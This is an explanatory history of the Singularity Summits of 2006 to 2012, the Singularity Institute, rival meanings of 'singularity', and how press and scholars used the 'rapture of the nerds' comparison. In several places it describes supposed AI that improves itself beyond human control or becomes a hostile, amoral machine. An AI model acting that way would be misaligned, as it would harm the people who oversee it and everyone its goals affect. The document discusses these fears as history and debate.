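# Press coverage of the Singularity Summits and the "rapture of the nerds" image

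## What were the Singularity Summits, and who ran them?

The Singularity Summit was a public conference on artificial intelligence and other new technologies. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit, ran it every year from 2006 to 2012, first at Stanford University and later in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. The Institute's staff believed that people might one day build machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines could be extremely dangerous. Reporters often wrote instead about people who hoped to live for ever, and a joke from science fiction, "the Rapture for nerds", became the standard jibe. The joke refers to the belief of some Protestants that Christ will lift the faithful to heaven at the end times.

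Part of the trouble lay in the word "singularity", which speakers on the same stage used for different things.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He asked whether anyone could prevent this and, if not, whether people could steer events to survive. He thought the intelligence might be a thinking computer, but he also suggested that large networks might "wake up" together with their users, that links between brains and computers might make users superhuman, or that biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge acknowledged an earlier use of the word.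 *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a reprint of the essay, quotes Stan Ulam's recollection of a talk with his fellow mathematician John von Neumann about progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

By 2007 the word "Singularity" had gained more meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute and its best-known researcher, distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

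The school of accelerating change holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so each century changes faster than the one before, but people intuitively expect the future to change only as fast as the past did. Something that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years, while a person who saw the first doubling and extended it in a straight line would expect elevenfold growth. The strong version of the claim is that these curves are smooth enough, and usually exponential enough, for forecasters to predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. The leading advocate was the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

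Vinge's own school, the event horizon, holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything people know. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could tell where Deep Blue would move would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue does, and by the same reasoning nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do. The listing for the organisers' first public event, which michaelroyames (2006) posted on an events site, similarly defined the singularity as an "event horizon" past which present models stop giving reliable answers.

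Yudkowsky placed himself in the intelligence explosion school, along with I. J. Good, the British mathematician who coined the phrase in 1965. In a passage reprinted in Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". In his strong claim, Yudkowsky likens this process to a nuclear chain reaction, because its course depends on how many further improvements each improvement sets off. If the average is 0.9, the chain dies out after about ten steps' worth of progress, but if it is above 1, the chain keeps growing until it meets physical limits, and it runs at the speed of transistors, which are much faster than neurons.

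Yudkowsky argued that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, extending Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts both the event horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the intelligence explosion, in which progress would by then have outpaced that trend. He complained that people mashed the schools into "Singularity paste". He was harsher about a fourth meaning, which he named Apocalyptism, the notion that some crazy nerds expect an unspecified "huge nerd thing" to happen and that it is all "geek religion". He blamed it on people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article.

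None of his three definitions promises eternal life. That promise came with Kurzweil, whose 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* describes a future in which tiny robots in the body and brain bring "vastly extended longevity" and humans merge with their machines. *Progress at light speed*, in The Christian Science Monitor, gave 2045 as Kurzweil's date for the singularity and told readers that people would live extremely long lives, or perhaps abandon their bodies and continue indefinitely in nonbiological form. Copying a person's mind into a computer in this way is called mind uploading, and it is hypothetical.

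Most of the warnings concern the intelligence explosion. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The Institute built its programme on that condition. Muehlhauser (2012) made the Institute's case that an uncontrolled explosion "could destroy everything we value" and that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. He also warned that the public associated "singularity" with several claims he did not intend to defend. Vinge's event horizon allows for either outcome. According to The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Vinge thought things could go wonderfully if machines made people cleverer and terribly if machines replaced them.

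### The Institute and the people around it

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. Within a year he doubted that high intelligence would make a machine benevolent, and he turned to what he called Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI designed so that its goals are good for humans.

The Summits began under Tyler Emerson, who was executive director from 2004 to 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) gave the Institute three long-term goals: to advance the science of "safe advanced AI", meaning systems that improve themselves; to explain the implications to society, with the Summit as the main example; and to encourage students to enter the field. Emerson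 wrote that he had created the Summit to widen the discussion because only a small group of scientists knew the central issues.

Klein (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008*, named Emerson, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel as founders. The Institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, names itself instead of Emerson in its own account, *Singularity Summit*. Kurzweil, the main draw, took part in all seven Summits. He had invented a reading machine for the blind and the first large-vocabulary speech recognition software to reach the market. Yudkowsky appears in MIRI's list of recorded talks and panels for five of the Summits.

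Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, moderated the first Summit with Emerson and hosted the second. In 2007 and 2009 he spoke about the singularity as a question about markets as well as machines. Myers (2009) reported in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence* that Thiel had given the Institute more than $100,000. By then Michael Vassar was its president, and the Singularity Institute (2009) also listed him as the contact on its news release. Vassar opened the 2009 Summit and debated the economist Tyler Cowen at the 2011 Summit on whether innovation had stagnated.

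### Seven conferences

The Institute and its sponsors paid the full cost of the Stanford event, about $110,000, according to a reader's comment under *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008). In the post itself, Yudkowsky wrote that earlier Summits had been "media successes" but had not raised money, and warned that this one would charge. Donors including Thiel promised two dollars for every dollar of ticket sales. By 2010, buyers could claim the ticket as a tax-deductible donation to the Institute, according to McCabe's *Singularity Summit 2010 in San Francisco to Explore Intelligence Augmentation* (2010). The sums mattered to the Institute, whose 2007 income McCabe had put in an earlier post at a little over $500,000, ten times that of the World Transhumanist Association.

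The rising price drew complaints. *$100 off for Less Wrong Singularity Summit 2011 on Oct 15* (Helm, 2011) offered a discount to readers of LessWrong, a discussion site close to the Institute. One reader asked why the Summit cost so much more than a fan convention, and another commenter attributed the price to a lack of corporate sponsors and the speakers' fame. The next year the price had reached $795, according to the news report that became Lifeboat News' *Circa 2012*.

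Attendance is harder to establish. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, saw "600 or so" people in San Francisco, but the commenter who priced the Stanford event thought that the 2007 tickets had brought in $50,000, which would mean a thousand sales at $50 each. The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* reports that the 2008 summit sold out. For 2012, The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012) gives only a forecast, made three months before the event.

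| Year | Place | Ticket | Attendance or seats | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford, Memorial Auditorium | Free | About 1,800 seats | michaelroyames |
| 2007 | San Francisco, Palace of Fine Arts | $50 | About 600 | Emerson; Bailey |
| 2008 | San Jose, Montgomery Theater | Fee, amount unknown | 500, sold out | Klein; The Daily Grail |
| 2009 | New York, 92nd Street Y | $498 | More than 800 | Myers |
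| 2010 | San Francisco, Hyatt Regency | $485 to $685 | 1,100 seats | McCabe |
| 2011 | New York, 92nd Street Y | About $485, probably after the discount | Over 700 | Helm |
| 2012 | San Francisco, Masonic Center | $795 | Over 800 expected | Lifeboat News; The Kurzweil Library |

### What the organisers told the press

A month before the first Summit, Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, forwarded the press release to a mailing list. The Institute had issued it jointly with Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which hosted the event, and the release included a separate contact for the business press and bloggers. The headline described the event as a conference on the future of "superintelligence". The opening defined the singularity as "a hypothesized creation of superintelligence as technology accelerates over the coming decades", which combines two of Yudkowsky's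 schools.

Kurzweil, the first person quoted, predicted that computers would pass the Turing test (a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation) by 2029, and that by the 2040s civilisation would be "billions of times more intelligent". Todd Davies of Stanford then added balance by saying that some people regard the singularity as unlikely, "or even dangerous and undesirable". Nobody from the Institute is quoted. Its main goal, "to ensure the creation of beneficial AI", appears near the end in a list of sponsors' self-descriptions, between those of a design studio and a student transhumanist club. Transhumanists think that people should use technology to exceed human limits, including ageing and death.

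Further down, however, the release listed one question for each of nine speakers, and none dealt with ageing or death. Most concerned control or safety. Kurzweil was to discuss whether the singularity would come gradually or abruptly and how humans would "stay in control". Yudkowsky was to discuss how people could shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, was to discuss whether superintelligence might reduce other risks to human survival, such as a war fought with nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules).

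The emphasis shifted over the next three years. In 2007 the organisers advertised the "promise and peril" of advanced AI, and Emerson spoke of a window in which people had "temporary but powerful leverage" over the outcome. The 2009 release, which McCabe also posted, advertised experts on "consciousness and life extension". It introduced the philosopher David Chalmers as a speaker on mind uploading and Aubrey de Grey as a scientist who sought to lengthen the human lifespan. Its selected speakers did not include Yudkowsky, and the Institute's worry appeared only in a closing phrase about "the benefits and risks of advanced technologies". A journalist working from that release had good reason to expect a conference partly about defeating death.

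### A mixed programme

MIRI's list of talks supports this. AI dominated in 2007, when the official theme was "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity" and Yudkowsky spoke both on his three schools and on "The Challenge of Friendly AI". Talks in other years covered a much wider range of subjects. In 2006 Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, spoke on the prospect of molecular factories. The 2008 talks covered subjects such as personal genomics and the X Prize, and of the fifteen titles listed for that year, only that of Marshall Brain's talk on robots and unemployment points to a harm.

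Ageing was a regular topic from 2009. That year de Grey compared the singularity with the "Methuselarity", his word for the point at which medicine outpaces ageing, and the novelist Gregory Benford discussed breeding for longevity. In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel spoke on "AI against aging", and the biologist Ellen Heber-Katz described a mouse that regenerates its tissue. In 2011 the Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov presented "Project 'Immortality 2045'", and Yudkowsky spoke on open problems in Friendly AI. Neuroscience connected life extension with AI, because some researchers studied the brain in the hope of copying it into software and others in the hope of learning how to build AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind, both spoke in 2010, Hassabis on combining neuroscience with machine learning.

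### The Institute and the University

Kurzweil also co-founded Singularity University, which is easy to confuse with the Institute that hosted the Summits. Backed by Google and NASA, it opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley as a teaching organisation meant to prepare future leaders for accelerating change, an aim that came from Kurzweil's school of thought. The Institute was a separate research group centred on Yudkowsky's fear of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Kurzweil was involved in both, and the line between them blurred further when Singularity University became co-producer of the Summit and, in December 2012, bought the event.

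## Where did "the rapture of the nerds" come from, and is the comparison fair?

The Rapture is a recent doctrine by Christian standards. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, dates it to the 1830s, when the preacher John Darby began promising that God would lift believers into immortal bodies. In the version that American bestsellers have spread since the 1970s, the faithful vanish first. Everyone else then lives through the Tribulation, seven years that descend into tyranny and war, until Christ returns to rule. Anyone who jokes about a Rapture for nerds therefore accuses programmers of expecting something to lift them out of death and leave other people behind.

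### A line in a novel

The Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod used the joke in *The Cassini Division* (1998), where the heroine, Ellen May Ngwethu, calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". She comes from a socialist society on Earth and is mocking the Outwarders, a faction of engineers who enslaved copies of other people's minds, settled at Jupiter, took apart a moon and built a wormhole. Her people believe that an uploaded mind is a machine with no inner life. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* includes her line alongside another description of the same expectation, "a kind of Transcendence stripped of mysticism".

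Ngwethu is wrong about uploads. Hanson (2000) pointed out in *MacLeod's Cassini Division* that she spends some time as an upload herself and discovers that they are conscious. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, reminded readers who quoted the line against the singularity that the nerds in the book were right, that "They had their Rapture" and stayed conscious through it. Ngwethu's side destroys them before long.

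MacLeod objected more to the nerds' characters than to their forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson told the mailing list of the Extropians, libertarian transhumanists who looked forward to indefinite lives and uploaded minds, that "people like us are clearly the bad guys". In Hanson's reading, MacLeod accepted that uploading and wormholes would work and condemned the nerds for selfishness. Hanson granted that the stereotype had some basis but thought it mattered little, because selfish nerds would never have enough power for their values to determine anything.

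MacLeod made the phrase known, but somebody else may have coined it. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), a September 2012 online discussion with two novelists who had just used the phrase as a title, a reader asked where MacLeod got it. Charles Stross, who knew MacLeod, replied that MacLeod said he had got it from somewhere else, but Stross could not remember the source. Members of the Extropians' list were natural targets of the joke, so it might have appeared there earlier. Hanson searched the list's archive in 2000 and found no mention of MacLeod's novel, though he half remembered a discussion. He was looking for the book and not the phrase, so his search is weak evidence, but no earlier use has come to light there.

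### How the phrase spread

Within a year, readers were using the joke as a synonym for the singularity. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, listed the novel's "Deep Issues", beginning with the singularity, and put MacLeod's phrase in brackets after the word as if to define it. Shalizi loved the book and meant no harm by the phrase.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and blogger who had spoken at the 2006 Summit, brought the phrase to the Summits' own audience in 2007, when he linked to the Institute's recordings on the blog Boing Boing. He praised the speakers, called the occasion "Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Summit" and explained the singularity as what MacLeod called "The Rapture of the Nerds". By then "for" had become "of". He then defined the singularity soberly, as the moment when people can build a computer as smart as a human and then a smarter one, after which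 the species will change irrevocably. He did not mention danger. He thanked a "Tyler" for the link, presumably Tyler Emerson, the Institute's director.

Stross used the phrase more narrowly, to describe what other people had added to Vinge's idea. In an interview that Canavan (2008) quoted, he complained that careless writers had misunderstood the idea and loaded it with "extra cruft", until the singularity became "magic pixie dust that could do anything" and a placeholder for the rapture of the nerds. People who repeated the phrase rarely kept that distinction. In September 2008 Richard Dooling, a novelist and law professor, published *Rapture for the Geeks: When AI Outsmarts IQ*. Despite its title, the book was largely alarming, and in it Dooling discussed smarter-than-human machines alongside the dangers of earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons.

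Doctorow and Stross published their comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* in September 2012, a few weeks before the last Summit. Most of humanity has left for a cloud of computers built from dismantled planets, and about a billion people remain on Earth. One of them, a Welsh potter who hates technology, must plead before a galactic tribunal that is considering whether to eliminate the rest. Pawel Frelik, who reviewed the novel for the Los Angeles Review of Books, thought that MacLeod's phrase had been "clearly dismissive and ironic" and that the novel used it the same way. The novelists described themselves as less hostile. Doctorow spoke of "measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt", and Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and said he would find it "kind of cool" if everybody uploaded to "AI heaven" tomorrow.

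### The engineers' magazine

The most direct use of the image as an argument came from *IEEE Spectrum*, the flagship magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published a special report on the singularity in June 2008. Glenn Zorpette's introductory editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, began with the wish to transcend death, which he found in every culture and age. Singularitarians, he wrote, think that within decades they will upload their consciousness and then never have to die, fall ill or even put up with "poor cellphone reception". He wrote that this hope explained the nickname "the rapture of the geeks".

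Zorpette named Kurzweil as the leading spokesman for this "life-everlasting version". He accused its adherents of wild extrapolation, a poor grasp of neuroscience and, above all, choosing timescales "so conveniently short" that they could hope to benefit. He also blamed journalists for the respectful and "essentially credulous" articles that kept appearing in the science press. He thought the believers' achievements in other fields let editors print such stories without losing their self-respect, as they would over a UFO story. His first answer to why a mere journalist should doubt that some people now alive will live indefinitely was "Because we all know it's wrong", which gives no reason.

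Zorpette conceded that some versions of the singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff" and that many smart people accepted one version or another. He also held that the brain is a computer, so all its functions, including consciousness, can be re-created in a machine: "It's a matter of time." His remaining disagreements with Kurzweil were about when this would happen and whether anybody could move a mind into such a machine. Fear of death might explain why people prefer a date 25 years away to one 400 years away, but it isn't evidence for the later date. His evidence for a later date was the intricacy of the brain and the agreement among neuroscientists in the issue that science knew almost nothing about how the brain makes consciousness. His belief that the nearer dates grossly overestimate the speed of progress has aged badly for machine intelligence, though uploading is still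 hypothetical.

The editorial barely mentioned the danger that worried the Singularity Institute. Zorpette wrote that science-fiction writers had imagined humankind as the prey of "synthetic savants", and he referred to "an annual conference at Stanford", which had by then moved elsewhere. Someone who read only the editorial would have thought the singularity was a plan for avoiding death. The rest of the issue was broader, with an article by Hanson on the economics of intelligent machines and a closing piece by Vinge.

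### Two accounts in a journal of religion

Scholars meanwhile took the likeness seriously and worked it out in detail, two of them in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, based his argument on four books, two by Kurzweil and two by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He called the ideas in them Apocalyptic AI and compared them with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation. In those texts, good people suffer in a corrupt world, God is about to intervene, and the saved will live for ever in a new kingdom in glorified bodies.

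Robert Geraci made the comparison point by point. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's writing, people suffer from having bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Evolution, now carried on by technology, takes God's place and is just as certain to succeed. The new kingdom is cyberspace, where uploaded minds live as software, and both even expect to bring back the dead by simulating them closely enough. The comparison fits better than the joke suggests. Kurzweil himself had called the work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion.

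Geraci also argued that such beliefs result from the surrounding Judaeo-Christian culture. He supported this by comparison with Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto ideas let people treat a robot as having a spirit. Japanese factories once brought in Shinto priests when they installed robots, and in 1928 some people offered prayers to a golden automaton made for the emperor's accession. The comparison makes it plausible that religion affects how people respond to machines. It is weaker support for the idea that Kurzweil's hopes come from Revelation, because people have had similar hopes nearly everywhere. Hughes found them in the Epic of Gilgamesh and in a Buddhist text in which people live to 80,000 in a kingdom without war.

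Geraci took no side on whether the forecasts are true. He thought them important "whether or not they are plausible", because they affect how people fund and discuss robotics. As evidence, he cited his survey, in which 30 percent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. But he recruited respondents through hobbyists' websites, and people who read a book don't necessarily believe it. When he visited Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's old university, many people at its Robotics Institute told him they had never discussed such claims. Geraci counted the engineers' special report as further proof of the movement's standing, even though most of its contributors had rejected the singularity or put it centuries off.

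James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, had co-founded an institute with Nick Bostrom. By his account, libertarians and Singularitarians had pushed the left off the World Transhumanist Association's board in 2009. He was therefore a rival of the Singularitarians as well as a well-informed critic, and unlike Geraci he wrote about the Singularity Institute by name. He thought most Singularitarians had a "Left Behind" expectation, named after the series of Rapture novels, that they and other "well-wired technorati" would merge with superintelligence while the rest of humanity might not. He classed Yudkowsky's group as the movement's "messianic" wing and considered its "semi-monastic endeavor to build a literal deus ex machina" magical thinking.

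### Dates, death, prophets and the elect

Critics who make the comparison first argue that Singularitarians (people who expect a singularity and think that people should prepare for it) resemble believers in the Rapture, because they expect the great event in their own lifetimes, hope to escape death, follow a prophet and count themselves among the chosen. The critics then infer that Singularitarians believe for the same reasons as the faithful, so their arguments can be ignored. Whether the comparison is fair depends largely on whose version of the singularity the critic has in mind.

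Kurzweil sets dates that he might live to see. He will turn 97 in 2045, and he counts on medical advances by 2029 to keep him alive until then. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he told the audience at the 2024 South by Southwest festival that by 2029 medicine would give diligent people back a full year of life expectancy for every year they lived, and more than a year after that. Asked whether anybody in the room would live to 500, he answered "Absolutely". He said his own death before 2029 "would be a setback". A reader in the discussion with Doctorow and colleagues quoted Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, who had noticed that people who predict a utopia always place it before their own deaths, as Kurzweil does.

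Vinge also gave a date. In *Technological Singularity*, a copy of his 1993 essay, he repeated the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years. To keep his own forecast from slipping in the same way, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He can hardly have chosen the date for comfort, since he expected the event to end the human era. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not include a date. He argued that if a machine surpasses people at designing machines, runaway improvement follows, and a person can accept this whether they expect the first such machine in five years or in five hundred.

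The charge of wanting to escape death divides the same people in the same way. It is true of Kurzweil and Moravec. But the idea of an intelligence explosion does not include a promise of escaping death, and a person who fears that an uncontrolled machine will kill everybody is not consoling himself. The Institute blurred the difference by including talks on ageing in its Summits. Its chief donor, Peter Thiel, blurred it too, since according to Hughes he was also the main funder of the Methuselah Foundation, which works on ageing.

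Kurzweil joked about the prophet comparison himself in *The Singularity Is Near*, which includes a picture of him as a street preacher announcing the end. He would say that he bases his forecasts on measured trends that anybody can check, and critics can indeed find trends that changed course or forecasts that failed. Vinge's school denies that this kind of prophecy is possible, because present models fail beyond his event horizon. Popular writers on the Rapture, by contrast, describe what follows it stage by stage, including how long the Tribulation will last.

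The idea of an elect, a group chosen to be saved, is clearest in Moravec's work. He expected descendants of human minds to spread through space and thought that an entity which failed to keep up with its neighbours was "likely to be eaten". Hughes saw in this "Tribulations and damnation for the late adopters", but he also reported that Singularitarians disagreed on the point, and that some expected enhanced humans and Friendly AI to treat everyone else with great compassion. An intelligence explosion would have no elect, because the first superintelligent machine would destroy or benefit everyone depending on its goals, whether they had warned about it or laughed at the warnings.

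### Rescue and doom

Singularitarians have objected to the comparison since before the Summits ended, most often on the ground that they rely on people instead of God. The pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, called the singularity "the opposite of religion" for this reason. Geraci claimed that the pattern of the story survives when engineers take over God's part in it. He never said that Kurzweil believed in God, so the objection hardly affects his argument.

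A better reply to the comparison is that Singularitarians are supposed to influence the outcome, whereas a believer in the Rapture can repent and wait but can't affect whether it comes or how it turns out. When the word "Singularitarian" first appeared in 1991, it meant someone who believes in the concept of a singularity, and later users redefined it to mean an activist. Hughes quoted a list of differences that somebody, presumably a Singularitarian, had added to Wikipedia, including that the outcome is uncertain and that the event is "contingent on human action". That fairly describes the Institute, which existed because its staff thought the result depended on work that somebody had to do first.

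Hughes answered that most Singularitarians think the technology will arrive whatever people do. Kurzweil insists that his trends have continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions. This puts Kurzweil closer to the Rapture than the Institute is, and Hughes made an exception for the small groups of computer scientists trying to write "friendliness code". But Hughes also described the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members welcome the comparison. They match their church's Millennium to the singularity, and they teach that transfiguration and resurrection may be ordinances that people perform for one another. So the Institute's activism separates it from Darby's followers but not from every religious movement that expects a new age.

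Apocalyptic belief has always included doom, so the Institute's defenders could not clear it of apocalyptic thinking by pointing out that it was warning people about extinction. In the popular story, the Rapture begins seven terrible years. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had already criticized this kind of belief in 2000. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, he described an "astonishing belief in an eschatological cataclysm in our lifetimes" (eschatology is the doctrine of the last things) and thought that many of his friends and colleagues accepted some version of it. He called what they expected "doom" and thought it as religious as any promise of paradise.

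But a comparison that covers both paradise and catastrophe, and both waiting and working, covers a great many forecasts. People who warned about nuclear war expected a man-made disaster in their own lifetimes and urged others to prevent it. If that is enough to make a belief religious, the label no longer separates foolish fears from sensible ones. Hughes seems to have felt this, as he wrote respectfully of Bostrom's work on catastrophic risks, including those from technology, because it pushed transhumanists towards regulation and security policy. He objected to Yudkowsky's remedy, a small private group that would build a benevolent machine to protect everyone else.

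Yudkowsky answered the charge of "geek religion" in his 2007 essay on the three schools, where he in effect asked critics to say which claim they were rejecting. Sullivan had ended his post two years earlier with the same request, "please, specify which Singularity it is that you're tired of!" This is a good answer to Zorpette, who conceded that other versions existed and then argued against Kurzweil's. It does not answer Hughes, who had specified the claim, named the Institute and still found a messiah in the plan. Nor does it address the resemblance to religion, since a careful thesis about machines may still attract people for religious reasons.

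### From resemblance to truth

Even if the resemblance were perfect, the critic's second step would still need an argument, because where a belief comes from does not settle whether it is true. Suppose someone puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at one in ten, then raises it to one in five on finding that many clever people are convinced. If she then learns that they would have been convinced in any case, out of fear of death or a longing for a grand purpose, their conviction is worthless as evidence and she should go back to one in ten, but she has no reason to go lower. The believers' motives do not refute Good's reasoning about machines that design machines, because that reasoning does not rest on anybody's testimony.

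The record of failed predictions gives critics a better argument. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), Hal Lindsey suggested that the end-times events could all happen within forty years or so of Israel's founding in 1948, but 1988 passed without them. Hughes cited a 2010 Pew Research Center poll in which 41 percent of Americans expected Jesus to return by 2050, roughly the date by which most Singularitarians expected their own event. If every earlier generation that thought itself the last was mistaken, the next one deserves some suspicion. Platt applied the same test to AI in his remark to Vinge.

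This record of failed predictions is real evidence, but it counts more against confident dates than against the warnings. First, nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so people would see only failures whether or not the danger was real. Second, critics and Singularitarians disagree about the right comparison. Critics group superhuman machines with the predicted ends of the world, while Singularitarians group them with aeroplanes and atomic bombs, which sceptics also dismissed before engineers built them. Dvorsky and Naam discussed these questions in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, after a writer in Popular Science called the singularity a faith-based initiative. George Dvorsky objected partly because speculative fiction has predictive power, and partly because of the "very real possibility" that technology will escape human understanding and control,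 which does not depend on anyone's hopes for eternal life.

Some of the best objections to the Institute don't depend on a religious comparison. Hanson told the Extropians in 2000 that stories in which a few nerds take over the world with something from "their obscure lab are just fantasy", because most change comes from broad social forces and large organisations represent many kinds of people. If he was right, a small group writing Friendly AI would have mattered much less than its members supposed, even if its reasons for trying were sober. To answer him, Yudkowsky would have to rely on his idea of a chain reaction, in which one machine's improvements multiply too quickly for the rest of society to keep pace.

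## What did reporters write about the Summits of 2006 to 2008?

On 12 May 2006, the day before the first Summit, the San Francisco Chronicle ran a preview by its staff writer Tom Abate. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against misuse of human genetic technology, reposted the opening. Abate asked whether technology was about to produce machines that could outsmart the people who made them, and what would then happen to "mere mortals". He defined the singularity as the point at which such an intelligence can rapidly improve its own programming and becomes so powerful that nobody can predict what it will do. This simpler version of Yudkowsky's chain reaction combines Good's intelligence explosion with Vinge's event horizon and leaves out Kurzweil's curves.

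Abate first quoted Yudkowsky, who thought that success would bring enormous benefits but that the result could be "very, very bad if we get it wrong". The press release that Yudkowsky had forwarded a month earlier quoted Kurzweil first and nobody from the Institute, so Abate probably got the quotation himself. He mentioned Kurzweil only later, among the speakers.

### Business plans for the singularity

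Two weeks later, Chris Taylor's *Readying a radical business plan* (CNNMoney, 2006) addressed people who hoped to make money from the change. Taylor reported Kurzweil's claim that the 21st century would bring "more like 20,000 years of progress at today's rate". Kurzweil also promised an end to pollution, hunger and poverty, the reversal of ageing, and a nanotechnology that would "turn even death into a soluble problem". Taylor called brain uploading "digital immortality" and wrote that Kurzweil was "dead serious" about it and was taking intravenous vitamins in the hope of living until then. Coverage of the first Summit therefore already included Kurzweil's promise of eternal life.

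Taylor's evidence came from Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory. Thrun had described the Grand Challenge, a desert race for self-driving cars run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. No car came close to finishing in 2004, but four finished in 2005. Taylor found it hard to think of a better example of exponential improvement, though two races are too few to show an exponential trend. Thrun expected reliable driving in cities by 2010, which was years too early. Taylor also imagined trucks that cross the continent without a break and mobile McDonald's restaurants to serve them. He invited readers to email him their own singularity-based business plans.

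The only danger Taylor mentioned in the column was that established companies would become vulnerable faster than before. He did not write about how humans would stay in control, although the organisers had announced talks on the subject. He granted that the singularity was easy to dismiss as a "crackpot concept", and he mentioned the picture of Kurzweil wearing a sandwich board, but he thought people who worked in technology would find the idea hard to argue with.

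### Killer machines and the "nerdocalypse"

The second Summit had AI as its official theme, and news coverage now opened with the danger. Abate (2007), in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, began with robots that could do everything "from cooking your eggs to enslaving your planet", then admitted that such AI had never arrived. He wrote that the participants were planning for a time, still decades away, when computers would start improving themselves without human approval. They wondered whether the result would resemble the kindly android Commander Data of *Star Trek* or the mob of killer machines in the film *I, Robot*.

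Peter Thiel told Abate that people can use any invention for good or evil, and that an "Orwellian state" might use AI. He was worried about bad people controlling an obedient machine. Abate's opening had described the Institute's worry about a machine that nobody could direct, and a Chronicle reader would have had trouble telling the two dangers apart. Abate also asked why anyone should take AI seriously when its promoters had oversold it for so long. Thiel replied that people had overcorrected and now underestimated it. Tyler Emerson conceded that computer scientists had vastly underestimated human intelligence, but pointed to narrower successes such as search engines, Deep Blue and the robot car that crossed the Mojave Desert in 2005. A chess news site reposted the article because Thiel was a strong player, and one reader there responded "Scary stuff".

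Marcus Wohlsen's report for the Associated Press probably reached the most people, because news outlets everywhere reprint the agency's stories under their own headlines. Fox News gave it a headline beginning "Scientists Fear". The science site PhysOrg ran the same text as AP's *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007). Wohlsen began by comparing the point at which machines become smarter than their makers to a black hole, where the laws of physics break down. In his fifth paragraph he reported that AI researchers at the Summit were calling for ethical guidelines to make sure the technology helped and did not harm. Rodney Brooks, a robotics professor at MIT, told the audience that "We and our world won't be us anymore".

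Wohlsen then turned to Friendly AI, writing that Yudkowsky's greatest fear was that a brilliant inventor would create a self-improving but amoral AI that turned hostile. This summarizes the Institute's concern, although "hostile" makes it sound more like *I, Robot* than it was. His report does not mention immortality. The closest it comes is a mention of brain implants that would let people think almost as fast as microprocessors.

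Wohlsen covered the mockery in one short paragraph near the end of his article. He wrote that unnamed critics mocked "singularists" for their obsession with "techno-salvation" and "techno-holocaust", or with what "some wags" called the coming "nerdocalypse". The critics also said that the predictions owed as much to science fiction as to science and might never come true. Wohlsen didn't adopt any of these words himself, and he gave the last word to Yudkowsky, who said that being unable to predict the exact day was "no excuse for closing your eyes and refusing to think about it".

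"Nerdocalypse" fits the Institute better than the older phrase "the rapture of the nerds" because it mocks people for expecting doom rather than rescue. Whoever coined it had at least noticed that people at the Institute were frightened.

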